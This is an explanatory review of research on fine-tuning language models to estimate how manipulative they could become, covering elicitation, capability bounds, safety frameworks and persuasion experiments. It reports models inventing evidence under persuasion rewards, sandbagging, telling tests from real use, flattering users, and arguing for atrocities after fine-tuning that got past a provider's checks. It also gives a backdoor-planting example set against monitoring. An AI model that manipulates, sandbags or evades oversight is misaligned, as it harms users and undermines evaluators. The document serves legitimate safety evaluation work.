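# Fine-tuning AI models to estimate how manipulative they could become

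## What fine-tuning a model to be manipulative is meant to show

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can change what people believe, sometimes by manipulating them. To find out how serious that danger is, researchers can observe a model as it stands. They can also fine-tune a copy, which means training it further, to make it as persuasive or manipulative as they can, and then measure how persuasive or manipulative it has become. They do this to learn what somebody else could build from the same starting point, and don't intend to release the manipulative copy.

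A recent experiment gives an idea of the gap that such training can open. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, cast Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A second language model played a stubborn juror, which began each case with a 10% probability of convicting. The prosecutor had three messages in which to raise that figure, and a fixed list of evidence to draw on. Before any extra training it raised the juror's probability by 0.49 on average and invented about one piece of evidence per game. The researchers then trained it for 100 steps with a reward that depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved. The average rise went to 0.86, where 0.90 was the most possible, and the inventions went to more than six per game. Nothing in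 the reward singled out invention; it paid for a juror who moved. (The juror was a program, so the figures do not carry over directly to people.)

Even the "before" figures are higher than anything an ordinary user is likely to meet, because the prosecutor had instructions to win. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in a thousand. That category covers any conversation that risks leaving users with a distorted picture of reality or acting against their own values, so it is not a count of manipulation, but it does suggest that the worst cases are rare when nobody asks for them.

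A model's default behaviour, with no retraining and no request to manipulate, is a guide to what today's users will encounter. Its behaviour when instructed to manipulate is a guide to what someone can get by prompting alone, and its behaviour after fine-tuning is a guide to what someone could get by retraining it. Fine-tuning also helps interpret low scores in the first two cases, which might mean either that the model cannot manipulate well or only that it does not do so.

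### How the training works

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it continues any text it receives. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights further, usually with far less data and computing power than the original training.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, this way on a published collection of short arguments for 56 claims on unpolarised topics. They removed the 280 arguments that relied on deception, so the training data contained only honest persuasion on harmless subjects. Then they had the model talk with simulated users who doubted some claim, without instructing it to persuade anyone. When the claim was a conspiracy theory, the model tried to talk the user into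 it 23% of the time before fine-tuning and 59% after. The whole project ran on a single graphics card, and the longest run took up to four hours, which suggests that people without large computing resources could do the same.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models that learned to manipulate from simulated user ratings, although nobody had set out to teach them to. Asking people after every attempt whether their opinion has changed is slow and expensive, so researchers may train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well a reply will score. In persuasion work, it predicts how far the reply would shift a person's opinion.

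Two kinds of model matter as starting points for fine-tuning. Companies train their commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal on a test looks much like an inability. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply instead, which removes that confusion. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it and the developer cannot later stop them. Evaluators use the word elicitation for all the ways to bring out a model's best performance on a task, from careful prompts and added tools to fine-tuning.

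### Having an ability and showing it

A model may be able to do more than it does on a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. By analogy, it would be fair to tell a model to argue like a veteran campaigner, but not to give it a finished script that had already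 won over similar listeners.

Nobody can easily show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a better prompt that the tester did not think of.

The definition also has a gap, which Greenblatt and colleagues point out. It covers abilities a person could exploit by prompting, but leaves out those that fine-tuning could easily bring out and that people with access to the weights could exploit. These matter a lot to the question of how manipulative a model could become. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, counts among a model's capabilities whatever would result from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning, or from the surrounding software that turns a model into a working system. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, instead set a budget, counting what a model can do immediately or after further work costing less than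 1% of its training. Some such limit is necessary because, with enough data and money, one could teach a model a great deal that it never had in it, and the results would then reflect the training data rather than the original model.

Capability also differs from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, quotes an example from the evaluation group Apollo Research in which GPT-3.5 was able to write harmful content but did not tend to. It usually declined politely, but users who got around its safeguards got it to produce such content.

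*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A chatbot trained to give balanced answers is not trying to change anyone's mind, so its ordinary conversations are poor evidence of how persuasive it would be if it tried. On this account, fine-tuning it to persuade is a way of making it try.

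But that means the training can change propensity and ability at once, which makes results harder to interpret. The rise from 23% to 59% that Chang and colleagues found is in attempts, so it measures propensity, not whether listeners would have believed the model. The belief shift in the Old Bailey games is closer to a measure of ability, but a model that had been holding back from inventing evidence would score higher once it stopped, even if it had learned no new skill.

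### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Researchers do not agree on one definition of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which also reports an experiment, defines persuasion broadly as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. One kind, rational persuasion, openly gives relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Another kind, manipulation, bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it works by forcibly restricting a person's choices.

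In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) had earlier distinguished persuasion, coercion and manipulation by what the target knows. A person who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who is aware but does not assent is being coerced. Manipulation requires some degree of covertness. They too class deception as one kind of manipulation, and their example of a kind that involves no falsehood is telling someone about real recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane.

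The two accounts agree on most cases but can differ on something like a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, which Carroll and colleagues mention as influence that is neither rational nor clearly manipulative. The smoker knows what the picture is for, so it looks like persuasion by the test of covertness. But an appeal to fear is one of the eight manipulative cues, or recognisable tactics, that Akbulut and colleagues count in a model's replies. In an experiment, whoever writes the scoring instructions decides how to classify such cases, so "manipulation" may cover different cases in two studies that both report it.

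Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation might depend on four things: covertness, harm, incentive (whether training rewarded the behaviour) and intent (whether the system can be understood as planning for the effect). Fine-tuning for persuasion makes the incentive clear, because the researchers wrote the reward. Intent remains unclear. It matters for deception, which is usually understood to require that the speaker believes the statement is false. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether the claims the models had invented were true. The models got worse at judging this as training went on, so some of the invented claims look more like errors than lies.

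Most experiments in this field measure persuasion rather than manipulation. Typically, people state an opinion, talk with the model and state their opinion again, and the researchers compare the change with that in a control group. The difference is the persuasive effect, which includes changes of opinion caused by good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and they count manipulative cues separately. In their experiments, how often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so the count cannot replace a measure of the effect.

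In the Old Bailey games, Wei and colleagues checked which of 42 strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation and false information were near the top, but plain logical appeal was also associated with larger shifts. A reward for changing minds does not distinguish between these strategies. So when fine-tuning doubles a model's persuasive effect, the model may have become more manipulative, better at arguing, or both. The result can show how much influence is available to someone who retrains the model, but finding out how much of that influence bypasses people's reasoning requires examining the conversations.

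### Where the method came from

Testing deliberately worsened models entered company policy in 2023, as part of a wider effort to catch dangerous abilities before release, mostly in weapons, hacking and autonomous action. Anthropic published its policy that September and included fine-tuning among the ways it would evaluate a model. It reasoned that a thief who stole the weights could almost certainly train the safeguards away within the 1% budget, so an evaluation for that risk should measure the model's underlying abilities, not whether the released version refuses.

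OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four risk categories and counted deception and social engineering under it. The scale ran from content about as persuasive as a low-quality article, through typical human writing such as a newspaper opinion piece, to content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. This scale again measured persuasion rather than manipulation. OpenAI committed to testing models before adding any safeguards, including "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", to see the worst case it knew how to produce. In its May 2024 framework, Google also promised state-of-the-art elicitation, but its first risk domains did not include persuasion.

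Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why prompting alone may not show what a model can do. Prompting does not reliably get the best out of a model, and small details can lower its performance. An earlier study, for example, found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and people keep discovering new prompts that bring it back, so results from today's prompts are only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. The researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that fine-tuning might get past some of these obstacles, and Greenblatt and colleagues later tested it on models with abilities hidden behind a password.

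Fine-tuning was not presented as a complete answer. Reinforcement learning can fail to find the behaviour it is meant to reward, and training on demonstrations may not generalise. A modest fine-tuning run also does not show what the model could do with extra tools, or after enough training to teach it something new. Anthropic conceded in its policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. Fine-tuning therefore gives a lower bound on how manipulative a model could become, though a higher one than prompting gives.

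*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that its public reports gave limited evidence that it had done so. One commenter recalled telling colleagues in 2022, when work on these safety tests was starting, that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Everyone agreed that it would, but almost three years later, the commenter wrote, fine-tuning was still not the norm.

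## Deciding whose use of the model the estimate must cover

How manipulative a model could become depends on who uses it. A team with the model's weights and a month to train them can do more with it than someone typing into a chat window. An evaluator therefore has to choose whose use the estimate covers before collecting any data. That choice determines whether prompting is enough or the evaluator has to fine-tune the model, and how much training is needed.

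### Four steps and a stand-in

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, the evaluator specifies a risk metric, a number for the real-world harm. Second, they construct a proxy task that resembles the harmful activity but is practical to test. Third, they use elicitation to try to get the model's best performance on the proxy task. Fourth, they extrapolate from that performance to a bound on the risk metric.

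The essay's example is an AI programmer that might plant backdoors (hidden security flaws) in a company's code. The risk metric is proportional to the number of backdoors planted over the whole deployment. The proxy task is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to plant backdoors despite monitoring. A red team (people who play the attacker) prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers then use statistics and game theory to estimate conservatively how many backdoors the model would plant in a real deployment.

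For manipulation, the risk metric might be the number of voters whose opinion a campaign could shift in a month by bypassing their reasoning. The proxy task could be a conversation with consenting volunteers, scored by persuasive effect, and elicitation would mean prompting or fine-tuning the model for that effect. Even careful elicitation can lead to a poor estimate, because the extrapolation is much shakier than in the backdoor example, where the test and the danger both consist of code. Volunteers know they are in a study and may be on their guard, which would make the measured effect too small, but they are paid to finish a conversation that a voter might abandon after one message. The change of opinion may fade before polling day, and some of it will come from good arguments rather than manipulation.

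Evaluators cannot test the actual scammer or propagandist during elicitation, so somebody else plays the part. Redwood Research calls this stand-in a "bounding adversary", and it has to be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. When it replaces people, evaluators need to check whether the red team has more labour and skill than those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, is probably larger and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for.

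The stand-in can also represent, pessimistically, how the original model might behave once deployed. An evaluator builds this kind of stand-in when they worry that something in real use will unlock behaviour that never appeared in testing, even without anyone trying to misuse the model. The techniques are much the same for both purposes, but the evaluator needs different arguments to show that the stand-in is dangerous enough.

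### A user who can only prompt

Most people reach a commercial model through an app or website and can change only what they send it. They can write elaborate instructions, try published tricks for getting around refusals, or generate ten replies and pick the best. To estimate what these users could achieve, an evaluator usually only needs to prompt a helpful-only model. This gives the evaluator an advantage, since the users still have to get past the commercial model's refusals.

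To rely on prompting alone, an evaluator has to rule out other reasons the model might do worse than it could. Redwood Research lists three: a leftover aversion to causing harm, a habit of imitating how people do a task when another way would work better, and sandbagging. Helpful-only training probably removes the aversion, because it shows up across many harmful tasks and the developer can include some of those tasks in the training. Sandbagging is harder to catch this way, since a model might do it only on the few tests that matter most. Imitation seems a real possibility in persuasion, because a model has read a lot of human salesmanship and may reproduce it even if it could do better.

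Outside evaluators need the developer's help to run this test. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, agree to give some independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The company may provide this access remotely, so an evaluator may be able to prompt that version but not fine-tune it.

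Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, so an estimate based on prompting alone doesn't cover everything those customers can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company can still detect an attempt to train away the safeguards and revoke access.

### An outsider who fine-tunes published weights

Here the evaluator has to fine-tune the model. According to the research that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews, removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Prompting a helpful-only model therefore covers only an outsider who does nothing more than remove the safety training. An outsider can also train the model to persuade, and in the Old Bailey games such training improved the prosecutor well beyond what instructions alone had achieved.

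"Outsider" covers people with very different resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, distinguishes four groups. Ordinary users run the model unmodified, with whatever methods they find online for bypassing its safeguards. Skilled developers have one machine and published fine-tuning tools, while professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the model developer's own.

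The estimate has to cover the most capable group likely to share its work, not just the most numerous group. A professional team can train a manipulative version and publish it, and ordinary users can then download it without training anything. Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune that this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

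Testing a smaller, cheaper model from the same family is risky. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared models with and without their safeguards, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities grew with size. Those tests covered biochemistry and hacking, and persuasion may not follow the same pattern, but the result is a reason to fine-tune the model that the developer intends to release.

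### The developer's own later training

A developer may make its model more manipulative without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Prompting the version from before the update, even a helpful-only copy, would have been a poor way to predict the new behavior, because that behavior came from later training.

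The simplest remedy is to test every new version before releasing it, and prompting may be enough for that. Fine-tuning is necessary when the developer wants a warning before it trains a new version. If it plans to train on user ratings, for instance, it could first train a copy on simulated ratings, as Williams and Carroll did, and see whether the copy learns to manipulate. Rewarding the copy directly for manipulation would test something else, since the developer doesn't plan to train the model that way.

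Someone also has to decide which changes call for a new test. Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing the affected parts after any material change in training data, post-training methods, model architecture, use of tools or form of release. Under the European Commission's code, companies also run lighter tests at points they may define by elapsed time, computing power or the number of users with access.

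### The model itself, once deployed

A model may also behave differently in use even if nobody has retrained it. Real conversations may contain something that the tests lacked, or the model may have been sandbagging. Prompting a helpful-only model is enough here only if the evaluator can show that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research describes three kinds of evidence for that: the model can't work out that doing badly on a test would benefit it, its score fits the trend from smaller models, or it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as one would expect.

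The first kind of evidence is getting weaker. Redwood Research judged that the models of its day were barely capable of such reasoning, but Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The other two kinds depend on knowing what score is normal, and it is hard to say in advance how persuasive a given model should be or which listeners should be hardest to persuade. An evaluator who takes sandbagging on manipulation tests seriously will therefore probably have to fine-tune the model, though the training may not overcome the sandbagging.

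Even a successful run of this kind gives no probability that the released model will try to manipulate anyone.

### What one training run can prove

Let C(B) be the largest persuasive effect that anyone could get from a model with effort B, where effort covers skill, data and computing power. Someone with more resources can always leave some of them unused, so C(B) never falls as B rises. Suppose an evaluator spends effort E and measures an effect M. Leaving aside measurement error,

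M ≤ C(E) ≤ C(B) whenever B ≥ E.

The run therefore gives a lower bound. It shows that the evaluator, and anyone better equipped, can produce an effect of M.

For a weaker actor with effort A, M is an upper bound on C(A) only if the evaluator did at least as well as that actor could have done. C(A) and M are both at most C(E), but this does not guarantee that M is at least as large as C(A). A well-funded evaluator who trains badly might reach 3 percentage points where a clever student could reach 8. The assumption is plausible when the evaluator has tried everything the actor would be likely to try, with more data and computing power. The actor also has to be weaker in every respect that matters, since a firm with a single computer and a million recorded sales calls may do better than an evaluator with a hundred computers and no recordings.

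In an example with invented numbers, a developer will publish a model's weights only if retraining cannot push its persuasive effect above 12 points. Prompting a helpful-only version gives 5 points. The evaluator then spends $1,000 on computing, uses 2,000 recorded conversations and trains three copies, which score 6, 9 and 7. The highest score is probably a little high by chance, so the evaluator tests that copy again on new participants and gets 8 points, with a margin of error of 2 points.

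For a student with $200, 500 conversations and the same published methods, the cautious ceiling is the top of the margin, 10 points, which is below the limit. For a political consultancy with $100,000 and 50,000 conversations, the result is only a floor, cautiously put at 6 points. The consultancy's real figure might be 9 or 20, and the evaluator cannot tell which without spending more or measuring how the effect grows with the budget and extrapolating.

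This qualifies the claim by Tse and colleagues that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, whereas simulated tampering, which includes malicious fine-tuning, provides "tighter upper bounds". Strictly, tampering provides a higher lower bound. It becomes an upper bound on what a particular group could get the model to do once someone has argued that the testers were at least as capable as that group. OpenAI's researchers, who fine-tuned their own open-weight model gpt-oss for dangerous tasks, acknowledged in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability.

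European guidance also compares testers with misusers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Commission's code must use elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model.

### What developers of open-weight models are asked to do

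Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They call for worst-case tests before release, with auditors who have full access to the weights. They also call for lower danger thresholds than for hosted models, because developers cannot monitor or recall published copies. In their view, a full release is appropriate only if the remaining risk is acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. They recommend restricted or staged access if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspending the release if the model crosses a red line. One of the red lines they adopt covers large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

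Tse and colleagues also ask how much a release would add to what people can already get. In the invented example, if the consultancy could achieve the same effect by fine-tuning a model that is already public, publishing another would add little. But small additions can add up over many releases, so they advise developers to review the total from time to time.

Current practice falls far short of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found that only gpt-oss came with a report of tampering tests. Those tests covered biology and hacking, not persuasion. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family satisfied its evaluation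 approaches 1 to 4, and most satisfied none.

There is no agreed standard test. Casper and colleagues point out that results depend on the learning rate, the length of training and the choice of data, and that fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. People can also merge it with another model or edit its weights directly. Trying every combination would cost too much. Making models resistant to tampering may not help much, since an attack that takes thousands of training steps may still need only minutes and tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the difficulty of getting suitable training data would hold attackers back. For persuasion it may not, since the Old Bailey prosecutor learned from a simulated juror and needed no recordings of people changing their minds.

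### When training methods improve after release

C(B) also changes with time. If someone publishes a better training method a year after a model's release, everyone can get more from the same weights with the same effort. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, and suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests works well while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. After an open release, the developer can warn people about a bad result but can't recall the model, so it has to forecast improvements before releasing the weights.

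*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after a model's original training increase efficiency about threefold each year. The estimate covers tools and prompting as well as further training, and it may not hold for persuasion. If it did, the student's $200 would buy as much a year from now as $600 buys now, and after about a year and a half it would buy as much as the evaluator's $1,000 does now (3 to the power 1.5 is roughly 5). The ceiling of 10 points would then no longer apply to the student.

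Progress also differs between tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used test scores from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed after further training, given the amount of computing power used in the original training. They fitted this estimate to earlier models and checked it against later ones. The top score barely changed on four of six tests, including knowledge and science questions, but it kept rising in mathematics, where an estimate based on older models would have been too low. None of the tests measured persuasion, which might follow either pattern because it benefits both from knowing the relevant facts and from planning a conversation several messages ahead.

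Developers have not dealt with this well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 25% for how it factors later improvements into its tests. The company equips the tested model with tools that a particular threat actor might use, but it takes those tools from "the current ecosystem". The European Commission's code calls for a safety margin for both later improvements and incomplete elicitation, and leaves each company to justify its size.

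## Measuring the model's manipulation before any training

A fine-tuned model's score is hard to interpret without a score from before training. In the Old Bailey results, the untrained prosecutor scored 0.49 and the trained one scored 0.86, so training accounts for only 0.37 of the final score.

The baseline in that comparison is instructed behaviour, since both prosecutors had the same instructions. An evaluator also needs the model's default behaviour. The two fit together:

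trained − default = (instructed − default) + (trained − instructed).

The first bracket is the effect of the prompt, and the second is the effect of training. An evaluator who measures only the default and trained versions will overestimate the effect of training, because a one-line instruction might have produced much of the same change.

The baseline is rarely zero. Sabour, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to neutral or manipulative AI agents while they made financial or emotional decisions. With the neutral agent, 35.8% of people moved towards a harmful option in the financial decisions and 12.8% in the emotional ones. With a manipulative agent, the figures were 62.3% and 42.3%. Manipulation therefore added about 27 percentage points in the financial decisions, much less than the raw 62.3%, and about 30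 in the emotional ones.

### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger study of instructed behaviour, with 10,101 participants in nine experiments. These covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with no extra training.

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated their support for a proposal, in finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they rated their preference between two food supplements. About a third of participants then read a set of static cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had been prompted to covertly move them towards one side. For half of these participants, the prompt also told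 Gemini to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, it didn't mention the cues and told Gemini not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It doesn't show how the effect of talking to Gemini differs from that of talking to a neutral assistant, the baseline that Sabour and colleagues used.

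Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if the person crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. They also measured action by asking people to sign a petition or agree to see an adviser, and then to give up some of their bonus payment. Depending on the subject, the money would go to a campaign group, into the chosen investments or towards a trial of the supplement.

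The researchers had a second language model check every reply that Gemini gave in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. The cue rate is the share of replies that contain at least one cue.

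The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set of mostly borderline replies, it agreed with human labellers only 57.3% of the time. But in a small sample of those replies, the experts and lay labellers agreed no better than chance, so the right answers are unclear. I expect the cue rate to be more reliable for comparing two prompts than as an absolute figure.

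### More manipulative cues, but little more effect

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the prompt told Gemini to use such cues, and 8.8% did when the prompt gave Gemini only the covert goal. The table shows the share of people who changed their beliefs or parted with money, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Static cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
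|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

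The study reports these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped and 175 did not when the model had instructions to manipulate, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, about 3.4.

Gemini clearly outdid the cards in finance and policy, by a larger margin in finance. In health, it outdid them only at flipping beliefs, and only when instructed to manipulate. When given only the covert goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as customer reviews.

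The cue rate in the policy conversations more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts. This doesn't show that the cues had no effect, because with around 500 people in each group, the result for flipped beliefs is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 10 percentage points. Across all three subjects, the instruction made a significant difference to three of twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. Nobody counted cues in the finance and health conversations, so it is unclear whether cues caused these differences.

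People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned some group, and less likely to in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. No individual cue was significantly associated with action. These are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to fear or guilt when a person is already resisting.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to act even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. The researchers pooled the conditions for these tests, so some of the difference may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or revise their answers, regardless of what they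 have just read. An evaluator who measures the baseline in one country and the trained copy in another could mistake a difference between populations for an effect of training.

### How close this comes to default behaviour

The 8.8% may differ from Gemini's natural rate of manipulation. The prompt did not ask for manipulation, but it gave the model a side to argue for and a reason to hide it, which an ordinary user's assistant does not have. It also prohibited deception, which may have lowered the rate.

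A set of synthetic dialogues, in which a language model played the participant, is a better guide to default behaviour. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini no side to argue for and asked it only to help the participant reach a decision. The cue rate in that condition was 1.9%.

The cue rates in these simulated dialogues may overstate those with real people. When the model had only a covert goal, the rate was 22.3% in simulated dialogues and 8.8% in real conversations. When it was instructed to manipulate, the rates were 64.5% and 30.3%. The researchers think the likely reason is that real and synthetic participants behave differently. Another possible reason is that the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no real people were at risk. If the no-goal rate is inflated by a similar factor, the rate with real people would be below 1%, but the study had no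 such condition with human participants.

Simulated people may also be too easy to predict. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models talk with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. A judge model scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies and for how well the user kept an independent judgement. When averaged by model and type of scenario, the two scores had a correlation of −0.89, meaning that users tended to show less independence where there was more manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues did not find such a consistent relationship in people. A language model playing a user may give way to manipulation because people usually do so in similar scenes in its training data, and a judge that has just processed the manipulation may be biased towards scoring the user as less independent.

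Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, compared what models recommend with and without a company goal. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take an airline's $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Before introducing a goal, they asked each of 15 models 20 times per decision which option it would recommend, and kept only the decisions on which it had a clear preference. They then made the other option the goal of the company running the assistant. Any increase in recommendations for that option must come from the goal, because the model had preferred the alternative when there was no goal.

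The nine open-weight models pushed the company's option in 13.9% of replies when the prompt contained no goal and in 54.1% when it contained one, an increase of about 40 points. Much of this increase was ordinary salesmanship, so the researchers also checked whether the models exploited weaknesses that customers had disclosed. The goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers who said money was extremely tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue. The corresponding figure for customers who said they were anxious was 6.7 points.

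These figures describe single replies to invented customers, and nobody measured whether a real customer would have accepted the voucher. The design still separates a model's default tendencies from the effect of an instruction, and it would also work for a fine-tuned copy.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

It would be unethical to test on volunteers whether a model can talk them into joining a terrorist group, so *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model tries to persuade. Its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless facts to acts such as torture and human trafficking. The prompt instructs the model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100, and a third judges whether each message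 is an attempt to persuade.

The evaluation counts an attempt whether or not it works. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the project, argues that an attempt that seems to fail may still raise doubts, or might have worked on a more vulnerable listener. The judge agreed with the majority view of three human labellers on 84% of messages, but it could not grade how strong an attempt was. On a scale of 100 levels, it matched the level requested in the prompt about 2% of the time, so the evaluation records only whether there was an attempt.

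Every model tried to persuade users of the harmless statements. On the most harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o more than half the time. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the most harmful acts, but when asked to talk a user into the same acts, it tried for 59 of them.

Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, using a method that gets past the service's checks on training data. The rate at which the model tried to argue for mass murder rose from 48% to 93%, and for human trafficking from 67% to 100%. Both versions were given the same instruction to persuade, so the increase came from the training rather than the prompt. The evaluation measured only the model's willingness to persuade, so it can't be used to tell whether the retrained model argues any better.

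Attempt rates also change quickly from one release to the next. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered the rate on the low setting to 75%. An evaluator could therefore get very different instructed baselines from the same model, and the choice of baseline would affect whether the change from fine-tuning looked dramatic or modest.

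### The same model on different tasks

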